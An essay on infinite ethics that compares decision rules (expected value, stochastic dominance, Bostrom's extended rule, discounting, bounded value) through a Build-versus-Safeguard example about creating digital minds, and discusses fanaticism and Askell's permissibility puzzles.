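A commenter on *On infinite ethics* takes the more moderate view that we should treat infinities only as "idealized limits" of finite processes, and that the paradoxes arise because people don't specify how they approach the limit. This explains well why the order in which we add up welfare matters so much. But if infinitely many minds really exist, they may have no correct order, so we couldn't use this advice to choose a limit.

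One could also follow Aristotle and accept *potential* infinities but not actual ones. In an endless succession of minds, only finitely many have lived by any date, so the infinite collection is never complete. But the worlds we are comparing include everyone who ever exists. To avoid the puzzle, we would have to deny that the succession is endless or that we can compare whole futures.

### How infinity could return

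Even if the future is probably finite, we can't be certain. Sandberg and Manheim accept a nonzero probability that physics allows infinite value. A commenter on their paper, *The upper limit of value*, puts the chance that we are wrong about the future being finite at more than 0.1%, which is too high to dismiss.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that some probabilities are too small to matter, but only when no possible evidence could convince us that the event had happened. A probability of 0.1% is nowhere near that small. Uncertainty about dark energy is another reason for caution, because they rely on the standard model of cosmology to show that the matter within our reach approaches a finite limit. A further problem is how to choose when one possible outcome is infinite.

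Even if our own future is finite, the whole population could also be Dedekind-infinite if infinitely many minds exist that we can't affect. This possibility led Bostrom to worry about paralysis.

Sandberg and Manheim reply that only the difference we make should matter to our decisions, and that this difference is finite. The Sum Preorder supports this reply, since it can compare any options that differ in only finitely many lives, as long as we count absent minds as zero. But the reply won't persuade someone who accepts Isomorphism or full Anonymity, which imply that even the engineer's rescue of a billion minds is no improvement.

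We might have some influence over certain background minds. After the stars have died, random fluctuations could occasionally produce a *Boltzmann brain*, a brain that forms by chance and thinks for a moment. Over endless time, infinitely many could form. Sandberg and Manheim argue that we can't affect how well these brains fare, except by destroying space, which would prevent them from existing.

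We might also influence infinitely many minds without causing anything to happen to them, which *On infinite ethics* calls acausal influence. In an infinite universe, infinitely many distant agents may reason exactly as we do. According to some decision theories, we should then choose as if choosing for all of them. Sandberg and Manheim think it would be "a bit perverse" to base ethics on these theories, since supporters usually defend the theories by their good consequences.

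If we accepted such a theory, the difference we make might no longer be finite. Suppose the engineer can save a billion minds at the cost of one, and infinitely many distant engineers face the same choice. If they all do what she does, both the gains and the losses are infinite, so the Sum Preorder doesn't rank saving the billion as better.

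## How should an agent choose when its options may have infinite outcomes?

A ranking of worlds doesn't settle what to do, because nobody knows for certain which world an act will bring about. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* explains the problem with three outcomes. An agent can take the middle one for certain or gamble between the best and the worst. The agent should gamble if the best outcome is vastly better than the middle one and the worst is only slightly worse, but not if the gaps are reversed, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

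Expected value theory weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This stops working when an outcome has infinite value. A 1% chance of endless good digital lives is worth 0.01 × ∞ = ∞, and a 99% chance is worth 0.99 × ∞ = ∞, so the theory treats the two chances as equally good.

Suppose a government must choose between two programmes. *Build* creates ten billion extra digital minds this century, each with a good life at level 1. *Safeguard* creates nobody directly, but raises the chance of an endless good future by one in a million, from 50% to 50.0001%. In the endless future, ten billion new minds live at level 1 in every century, forever. Without it, there are no further minds. We assume for now that the endless future would contain the same minds under either programme.

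| Outcome | Probability under Build | Probability under Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Endless future plus the extra ten billion | 50% | 0 |
| Endless future only | 0 | 50.0001% |
| The extra ten billion only | 50% | 0 |
| No further minds | 0 | 49.9999% |

Both programmes have infinite expected value, and they still would if Safeguard raised the chance to 99%. If the long future were finite, we could compare them easily. A one-in-a-million chance of 10¹⁶ lives is worth ten billion lives, so Safeguard would be better if the long future held more than 10¹⁶ lives, and Build would be better if it held fewer.

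### Comparing prospects mind by mind

We could instead look at how each programme changes each possible mind's prospects. Arntzenius (2014), in *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, proposes comparing acts by their expected effects without first giving each world a total. In one version, we work out each mind's expected welfare under both acts, counting non-existence as zero, and add up the differences. This is the Weak People Criterion with expected instead of actual welfare.

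Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a weaker principle, *Sum of Value-Probability Differences*, for comparing two options. For each possible mind and each welfare level, we subtract the probability that the mind lives at that level under the second option from the probability under the first. We multiply each difference by the welfare level and add the results. The first option is better if the sum is positive, or positively infinite, whatever order we add in.

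Under Safeguard, each of the extra ten billion minds loses a guaranteed life at level 1, for a total loss of ten billion. But each of infinitely many minds gains an extra one-in-a-million chance of a life at level 1, which adds up to an infinite gain. Safeguard is therefore better. By the same reasoning, a 99% chance of the endless future is better than a 1% chance.

The principle doesn't cover every easy case. Suppose an infinite population has a 10% chance of existing, and we can raise the chance that everyone in it lives at welfare level 2 instead of level 1 from 5% to 5.1%. This is clearly an improvement, but the principle doesn't apply because the sum contains infinitely many positive terms for level 2 and infinitely many negative terms for level 1. Tarsney and Wilkinson fix this by measuring welfare from a baseline. If the baseline is level 1, the negative terms become zero and the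 improvement counts as infinite.

Options are harder to compare when they would benefit different minds. Askell describes a choice between a 10% chance of making one infinite population happy and a 90% chance of making another happy. The two populations have no members in common. The 90% chance seems much better, but infinitely many possible minds have better prospects under each option, so comparing the options mind by mind doesn't show which is better. Our ranking of Safeguard above Build therefore depends on assuming that the endless future would contain the same minds either way.

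### Better prospects for everyone, but a worse outcome for certain

*Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020) uses a case called *Egregious Energy* to show that improving everyone's prospects can make the outcome certain to be worse. A new energy source will benefit some people for a limited time, but its pollution will harm everyone who comes later. Nobody knows when the benefits will start. The table gives each person's gain or loss compared with not using the energy source.

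| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected change | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

Everyone has a positive expected gain, so comparing people one by one favours the energy source. But in every possible outcome, the gains are finite and each later group loses one unit in total, so the losses add up to infinity.

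This can't happen in a finite population with finite expected values, because the sum of people's expected gains equals the expected total gain. It also requires infinitely many possible outcomes. Meacham, who like Arntzenius takes expectations person by person, assumes finitely many outcomes, so his theory doesn't cover this case.

Wilkinson thinks we should reject the energy source because a decision theory ought to help us bring about better outcomes. He also points out that we could replace each possible outcome with an equally good one by using the early gains to cancel some of the losses. Nobody would then have a positive expected gain, so the person-by-person method would now lead us to reject the energy source, even though every outcome was as good as before. But everyone affected could reasonably want the energy source for their own sake, and someone who thinks we should care about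 people's prospects, not totals, might accept it for that reason.

### Stochastic dominance

Wilkinson prefers to start from *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to lead to something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so. The rule applies only if we can rank all the outcomes. It ranks a 99% chance of the endless future above a 1% chance without assigning either a total value.

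But stochastic dominance doesn't settle the choice between Build and Safeguard. Safeguard is slightly more likely to lead to an outcome at least as good as the endless future alone, while Build is more likely to lead to one at least as good as the endless future plus ten billion extra lives. Neither option dominates the other, so a cautious government could choose Build without violating the principle.

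Wilkinson therefore adds a rule that compares the gaps between outcomes, which he calls *Expectations of Differences*. We can apply it by treating ten billion good lives as one unit:

1. Going from no further minds to the extra ten billion is a gain of one unit. Build is more likely to achieve at least this much, by 49.9999 percentage points.
2. Going from the endless future to the endless future plus the extra ten billion is also a gain of one unit. Build is more likely to achieve this by 50 percentage points.
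3. Together, these give Build an advantage of just under one unit.
4. Going from the extra ten billion to the endless future is a gain of more than any finite number of units, so we can safely count it as at least ten million.
5. Safeguard is more likely to achieve at least the endless future by one in a million. Multiplied by ten million units, this gives it an advantage of at least ten units.

Safeguard is therefore better under this rule. Wilkinson derives the rule from stochastic dominance and three further principles, including *Independence*, which says that mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportions doesn't change their ranking. The rule also implies that an agent should reject the energy source in Egregious Energy. But it allows a chance of an infinite gain, however small, to outweigh a large and certain finite gain.

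### Bostrom's extended decision rule and fanaticism

Bostrom considers another replacement for expected value, the *extended decision rule*:

1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad. Subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Choose the act for which the difference is largest.
2. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

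The rule favours Safeguard because Safeguard raises the chance of infinite good. If neither programme changed that chance, the second step would favour Build. The rule can therefore often support ordinary choices, such as feeding the starving, even for someone who thinks the world is probably infinite.

But the government would have to choose Safeguard even if it raised the chance by only one in 10¹⁰⁰ and Build created far more than ten billion lives. Bostrom calls this the *fanaticism problem*. In his example, the rule requires an act that is certain to wipe out a million species like ours if the act raises the probability of infinite good by 0.00000000000001% and nothing offsets that increase.

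Very large finite values can also lead to fanaticism. If the long future held 10⁵⁸ lives, Safeguard would be better than Build even if it raised the chance of that future by only one in 10⁴⁷. At one in 10⁴⁹, Build would be better. If the future were infinite, any increase in its chance, however small, would make Safeguard better.

One reply is that the far-fetched possibilities cancel out. For every story in which an act brings about infinite good, we can invent another in which it brings about infinite bad. Bostrom doubts that they cancel exactly, because our probabilities depend on hunches, analogies and what various authorities say, and these are very unlikely to balance perfectly. If they don't, an agent could have to make an enormous sacrifice because of a slight hunch.

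Another reply is that the most likely infinite scenarios favour sensible acts. Perhaps our descendants will discover new physics and create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger would then be good because it raises the chance that our descendants survive and use this power well, and genocide would be bad because it lowers that chance. This would make the rule's advice less alarming, but it seems to give the wrong reason for avoiding genocide, and it relies on our having the right beliefs about speculative physics.

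The rule has a further weakness when the rest of the universe is infinite. If the government were certain that infinitely many good and infinitely many bad lives already existed elsewhere, neither programme would affect the first step, and the second step would have no possible finite world to consider. The rule can therefore guide the choice only if the government has some doubt about its cosmology.

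Bostrom is slightly more hopeful about theories that also include rules against killing, lying and so on. Such a theory could forbid destroying a million species no matter how much infinite good was at stake. It would still favour Safeguard over Build, since neither programme breaks these rules.

### Counting only what the act changes

Bostrom's *causal approach* evaluates the changes an act causes, not the value of the whole world. Suppose an infinite line of people are alternately happy and unhappy, and we can raise one person's welfare by one unit. On this approach we should do it, because the act causes a gain of one unit, even though the total value of the line is undefined before and after.

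An aggregationist has to accept the odd consequence that we should perform the act even though it doesn't increase the total value of the world. Someone who has already given up totals and compares worlds by adding up the differences between them can deny that this is a problem, since on that view the act does make the world better.

The approach is harder to apply to Safeguard, which might cause an infinite change and so has an infinite expected change. This seems to favour Safeguard over Build, but the ten billion minds that Build creates might also help bring about an endless future, or prevent one. If we give each of these possibilities a nonzero probability, Build's expected change is undefined and we can no longer compare the programmes by their expected changes.

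We could try to prevent this by ignoring everything that a signal travelling at the speed of light couldn't reach. Bostrom gives two objections. If faster-than-light influence turned out to be possible, it would be wrong to ignore the people it affected. And in some cosmological models, such as a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, an act could affect infinitely many people without anything travelling faster than light.

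### Ignoring small probabilities, or infinity itself

Perhaps an agent should ignore outcomes below some probability, but a useful threshold is hard to find. A threshold high enough to exclude an infinite world would also exclude a meltdown at a particular reactor, which Bostrom considers less likely. The agent would then have to ignore the risk of such an accident.

It is also unclear which probability we should compare with the threshold when choosing between Build and Safeguard. The endless future has a probability of about 50%, which is too high to ignore, so Safeguard stays ahead if the threshold applies to outcomes. But Safeguard has only a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, and a high enough threshold applied to that chance would favour Build.

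Bostrom also considers ignoring all infinite possibilities, however likely they are, which he calls wearing *infinity shades*. Build would then be better, because Safeguard helps only if the endless future happens. But ignoring these possibilities can distort ordinary decisions. Suppose a research council can fund either a group studying a theory that the universe is infinite or one studying a theory that it is finite. The first group has the stronger proposal, and funding does more good if it goes to the group whose theory is true. A council wearing infinity shades would fund the second group, because it ignores every possibility in which the first group is right.

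### Acting as one of infinitely many

If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many exact copies of the government facing the same choice. Bostrom describes an approach called *class action*, in which we evaluate what all the copies do together, and a version in which we evaluate the general acceptance of a rule. Saving a drowning child then counts as part of a policy that saves infinitely many children. If the copies are spread roughly evenly through space and time, the policy could also raise the world's value density, its average value per unit of space and time.

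This could reduce fanaticism. Ordinary acts would have a strong link to infinite good, much stronger than their link to a speculative future technology. But Bostrom notes that fanaticism returns if some infinite values are greater than others and take priority over them.

Class action doesn't help much with our example. If every copy chooses Build, infinitely many extra lives will exist. If every copy chooses Safeguard and their chances are independent, about one copy in a million will succeed because of that choice, which also adds infinitely many lives. We would have to compare the results by value density, so the answer could depend on how closely the minds were packed.

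### Discounting and bounded value

Another option is to discount future welfare, which makes the value of the endless future finite. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each century counts about 37% as much as the one before it. The endless future is then worth about 16 billion lives now, and a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth about 16,000, so Build is far better. Safeguard would be better only if the discount rate were below about one part in a million per *century*.

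The obvious problem with discounting over time is that a mind's welfare counts for less merely because it lives later. Bostrom adds that an infinite universe would also require discounting by distance, which seems absurd. No fixed rate works in every possible world. If the population tripled every century, it would outgrow a 1% annual discount, and the total would be infinite again. Under known physics, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so any steady discount rate would eventually outpace that growth and keep the total finite. But a small chance that this physics is wrong could make the expected total infinite again.

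We could instead put an upper limit on how good a world can be. Suppose a world with N good lives has value N/(N + K), where K is the number of lives needed to reach half the maximum. The endless future then has a value of 1. If nobody else exists, Build adds value only when the endless future doesn't happen, so its expected gain is

½ × 10¹⁰/(10¹⁰ + K).

Safeguard's expected gain is 0.000001. If K is a trillion, Build's expected gain is about 0.005, so Build is clearly better. Safeguard becomes better when K is more than about five quadrillion. This approach avoids fanaticism because no outcome is worth more than 1, but the choice depends heavily on the value we pick for K.

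An upper limit also helps with gambles whose outcomes are all finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention the St Petersburg game. In a version with digital minds, an agent tosses a coin until it lands heads, then creates two minds if this happened on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one mind to the expected number (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the expected number is infinite, although the coin will almost certainly land heads at some point and the agent will then create a finite number.

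The drawback of an upper limit is that an extra life adds less when more people already exist, however far away they are. Bostrom shows that this can lead back to paralysis. If the universe already contains infinitely many good lives, the value from good lives has already reached the limit, and neither Build nor Safeguard can increase it.

### When can we ignore the rest of the universe?

Adding up differences lets us ignore everyone an act doesn't affect, as with the engineer's rescue of a billion minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend this point to effects that we can't predict. Suppose a coin toss decides whether infinitely many distant minds will all live at level 1 or all live at level 0. They will get level 1 on heads if the engineer rescues the billion, and on tails if she doesn't. Her choice could change every one of their lives, but each of them has a 50% chance of level 1 either way,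 so she can ignore them.

This may describe our own situation. Our acts could affect which Boltzmann brains will form by chance after the stars have died. But it is hard to see how we could have evidence that any particular brain is more likely to form if we do one thing than if we do another. Meacham reports that Arntzenius notes that most agents believe their acts will affect welfare only in a finite region.

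This reassurance fails if the prospects of infinitely many minds differ even slightly between the options. If some minds gain and others lose, the total gain and the total loss can both be infinite, however small the individual differences are. Bostrom's doubt about exact cancellation is therefore a serious challenge here too. I find exact equality plausible for Boltzmann brains, where we have no relevant evidence, but much less so for the future of our own civilisation.

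Tarsney and Wilkinson give three examples of predictable effects that their principle can't rank:

- We can raise the chance of an endless future from 50% to 51%, but it would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones.
- An endless future of this mixed kind is equally likely whatever we do, but our choice determines which minds will live in it.
- We can raise the chance that an endless society will have welfare levels of 2 and 6 instead of 3 and 4, with infinitely many minds at each level. Some minds then have worse prospects, while others have better ones.

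These examples matter for Safeguard because we assumed that every life in the endless future would be good. If infinitely many would be good and infinitely many bad, the principle no longer favours Safeguard, but it doesn't favour Build either. Build's ten billion extra lives don't change this, because a finite amount makes no difference when both the gains and the losses are infinite.

### What is permissible when outcomes are incomparable?

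Suppose we can cure fifty sick people, and doing so will change who is born at all later times. The future will contain infinitely many people at level 1 and infinitely many at level 0 whether or not we cure them, but our choice will affect who those people are. Under the Weak People Criterion, neither outcome is at least as good as the other. Askell uses this case to show how such incomparability affects what we are morally permitted to do.

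If an act is permissible unless some alternative has a better outcome, we may leave the fifty people sick. If an act is permissible only when its outcome is at least as good as every alternative's, it is wrong to cure them and also wrong to leave them sick. Neither rule gives the obvious answer that we should cure them.

One could appeal to a duty to help people when doing so requires little sacrifice. Askell argues that this doesn't solve the problem if we also accept some principles that many opponents of consequentialism would endorse. One of these, *Infinite Act Pareto*, forbids an act if an available alternative would lead to the same people existing, with infinitely many of them better off by at least some fixed amount and nobody worse off. She also assumes that it doesn't matter morally which particular people are affected, and that we can rearrange who they are without changing anything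 else.

Askell then describes six acts. When the only options are one of these acts and the next, the first is permissible and the second is not. Likewise, when the only options are the sixth act and curing the fifty people, only the sixth act is permissible. If permissibility can't form a cycle like this, curing them can't be the only permissible option in the original choice. The same argument applies to torturing fifty happy people for no reason. Someone who thinks that some duties hold whatever the consequences can reject Infinite Act Pareto, but would then have to follow those duties even when infinitely many people suffer as a result.

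Uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. In an earlier reply to Askell, the writer on *Marginal Revolution* suggested letting the finite case decide when the infinite outcomes are incomparable. Askell considers a principle of this kind, which she calls *Naïve Dominance*:

- **Naïve Dominance:** if an act has a better outcome than an alternative in some possible state of the world, and is not worse in any state, the alternative is impermissible.
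- **No Infinite Risks:** an act is impermissible if it might make infinitely many people worse off by some fixed amount than an alternative would, and the alternative has no chance of doing the same to infinitely many people compared with the act.

Both seem reasonable, but they conflict in the following case. There is a 90% chance that the world is finite and our choice affects only fifty people. There is a 10% chance that it is infinite and our choice affects three infinite groups.

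| Act | Fifty people, if the world is finite | Group 1, if infinite | Group 2, if infinite | Group 3, if infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Askell's table gives the fifty people level 0 under B, but her argument works only if their level under B is between their levels under A and C, so the table here uses 1. A is better than B in the finite world, and the two are incomparable in the infinite one. Naïve Dominance therefore favours A over B, and by the same reasoning B over C. But everyone in group 2 is better off under C than under A, and groups 1 and 3 are equally well off under both. No Infinite Risks therefore favours C over A, so the three rankings form a cycle.

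Naïve Dominance seems the less plausible principle, because it treats incomparable outcomes as if they couldn't matter to the choice. But rejecting it isn't enough to preserve the claim that we must cure the fifty people. Suppose A cures them and B leaves them sick. C and D are the same as A and B, except that groups 1 and 3 trade places.

| Act | Fifty people, if the world is finite | Group 1, if infinite | Group 2, if infinite | Group 3, if infinite |
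|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If we must choose A over B, we must also choose C over D, since the two pairs differ only in the identities of the people. But No Infinite Risks favours B over C and D over A, because of group 2. The choices again form a cycle, with A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A.

Anyone who rejects fanaticism has a reason to reject No Infinite Risks, since it puts avoiding even the tiniest chance of harming infinitely many people ahead of any finite benefit. Askell thinks rejecting No Infinite Risks would cut even the most basic link between an act's permissibility and its outcomes. I think her claim goes too far, because we could give weight to infinite harms without giving them absolute priority. But this reply doesn't help with her puzzle about the six acts, where the outcomes are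 certain.

Tarsney and Wilkinson's point about prospects may help more in practice. Askell's tables specify which groups will benefit from each act. If curing the fifty people changes who exists later but leaves every possible person's prospects the same, we can ignore those later people and cure the fifty. This gives us an answer based on what we know, though the actual outcomes may be incomparable.

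### Longtermism in an infinite world

Longtermism is roughly the view that the value of what we do now depends mainly on its effects on the far future. A common argument for it is that the future could contain an enormous number of people, so even a small change in its prospects could matter more than anything we do for people alive today. Safeguard is the kind of act that longtermists often favour.

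The possibility of an endless future seems to strengthen the case for longtermism, but it may also leave us unable to compare the options that longtermists care about most. Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that if we extend expected total value to infinite worlds and can still compare our options, infinite effects should take absolute priority, and almost all of these lie in the far future. We can compare options for breakfast as usual, because the choice probably makes no difference to humanity's chance of survival. But trying to prevent extinction or influence the values of future societies could affect the prospects of infinitely many minds, and these effects may make our options incomparable.

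Tarsney and Wilkinson consider some ways to avoid the problem by giving up expected total value, such as discounting, ignoring small probabilities, or counting only people who will exist whatever we choose. On the last view, neither Build nor Safeguard has any value in our example, since both only affect who comes into existence. They find these alternatives less plausible than their own approach, but they admit that nobody has found the correct way to extend expected total value to infinite worlds. The forum post *Eternal futures and finite agency* challenges their claim that we can still act meaningfully by influencing finite parts of an infinite world.

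The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On infinite ethics* that longtermists who care about the far future because so much is at stake can't easily ignore a chance that infinitely more is at stake. Any probability above zero that we can influence infinitely many lives is enough to raise this problem. Even if we ignored infinities in practice, he thinks, our moral principles would still have to apply to infinite worlds. He suggests aiming for a wise and technologically mature civilisation that could understand these questions better. This would favour something like Safeguard as a way to learn what to do, without assuming that we already know how to value an endless future.

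One commenter on *On infinite ethics* argues that we should give zero probability to a *hypercomputer*, a machine that could perform infinitely many computations in a finite time, because an observer with limited computing power could never tell it from a finite approximation. But being unable to confirm that such a machine exists doesn't make it impossible, and ordinary updating on evidence can never raise a probability of zero. An endless succession of digital minds also wouldn't need a hypercomputer.
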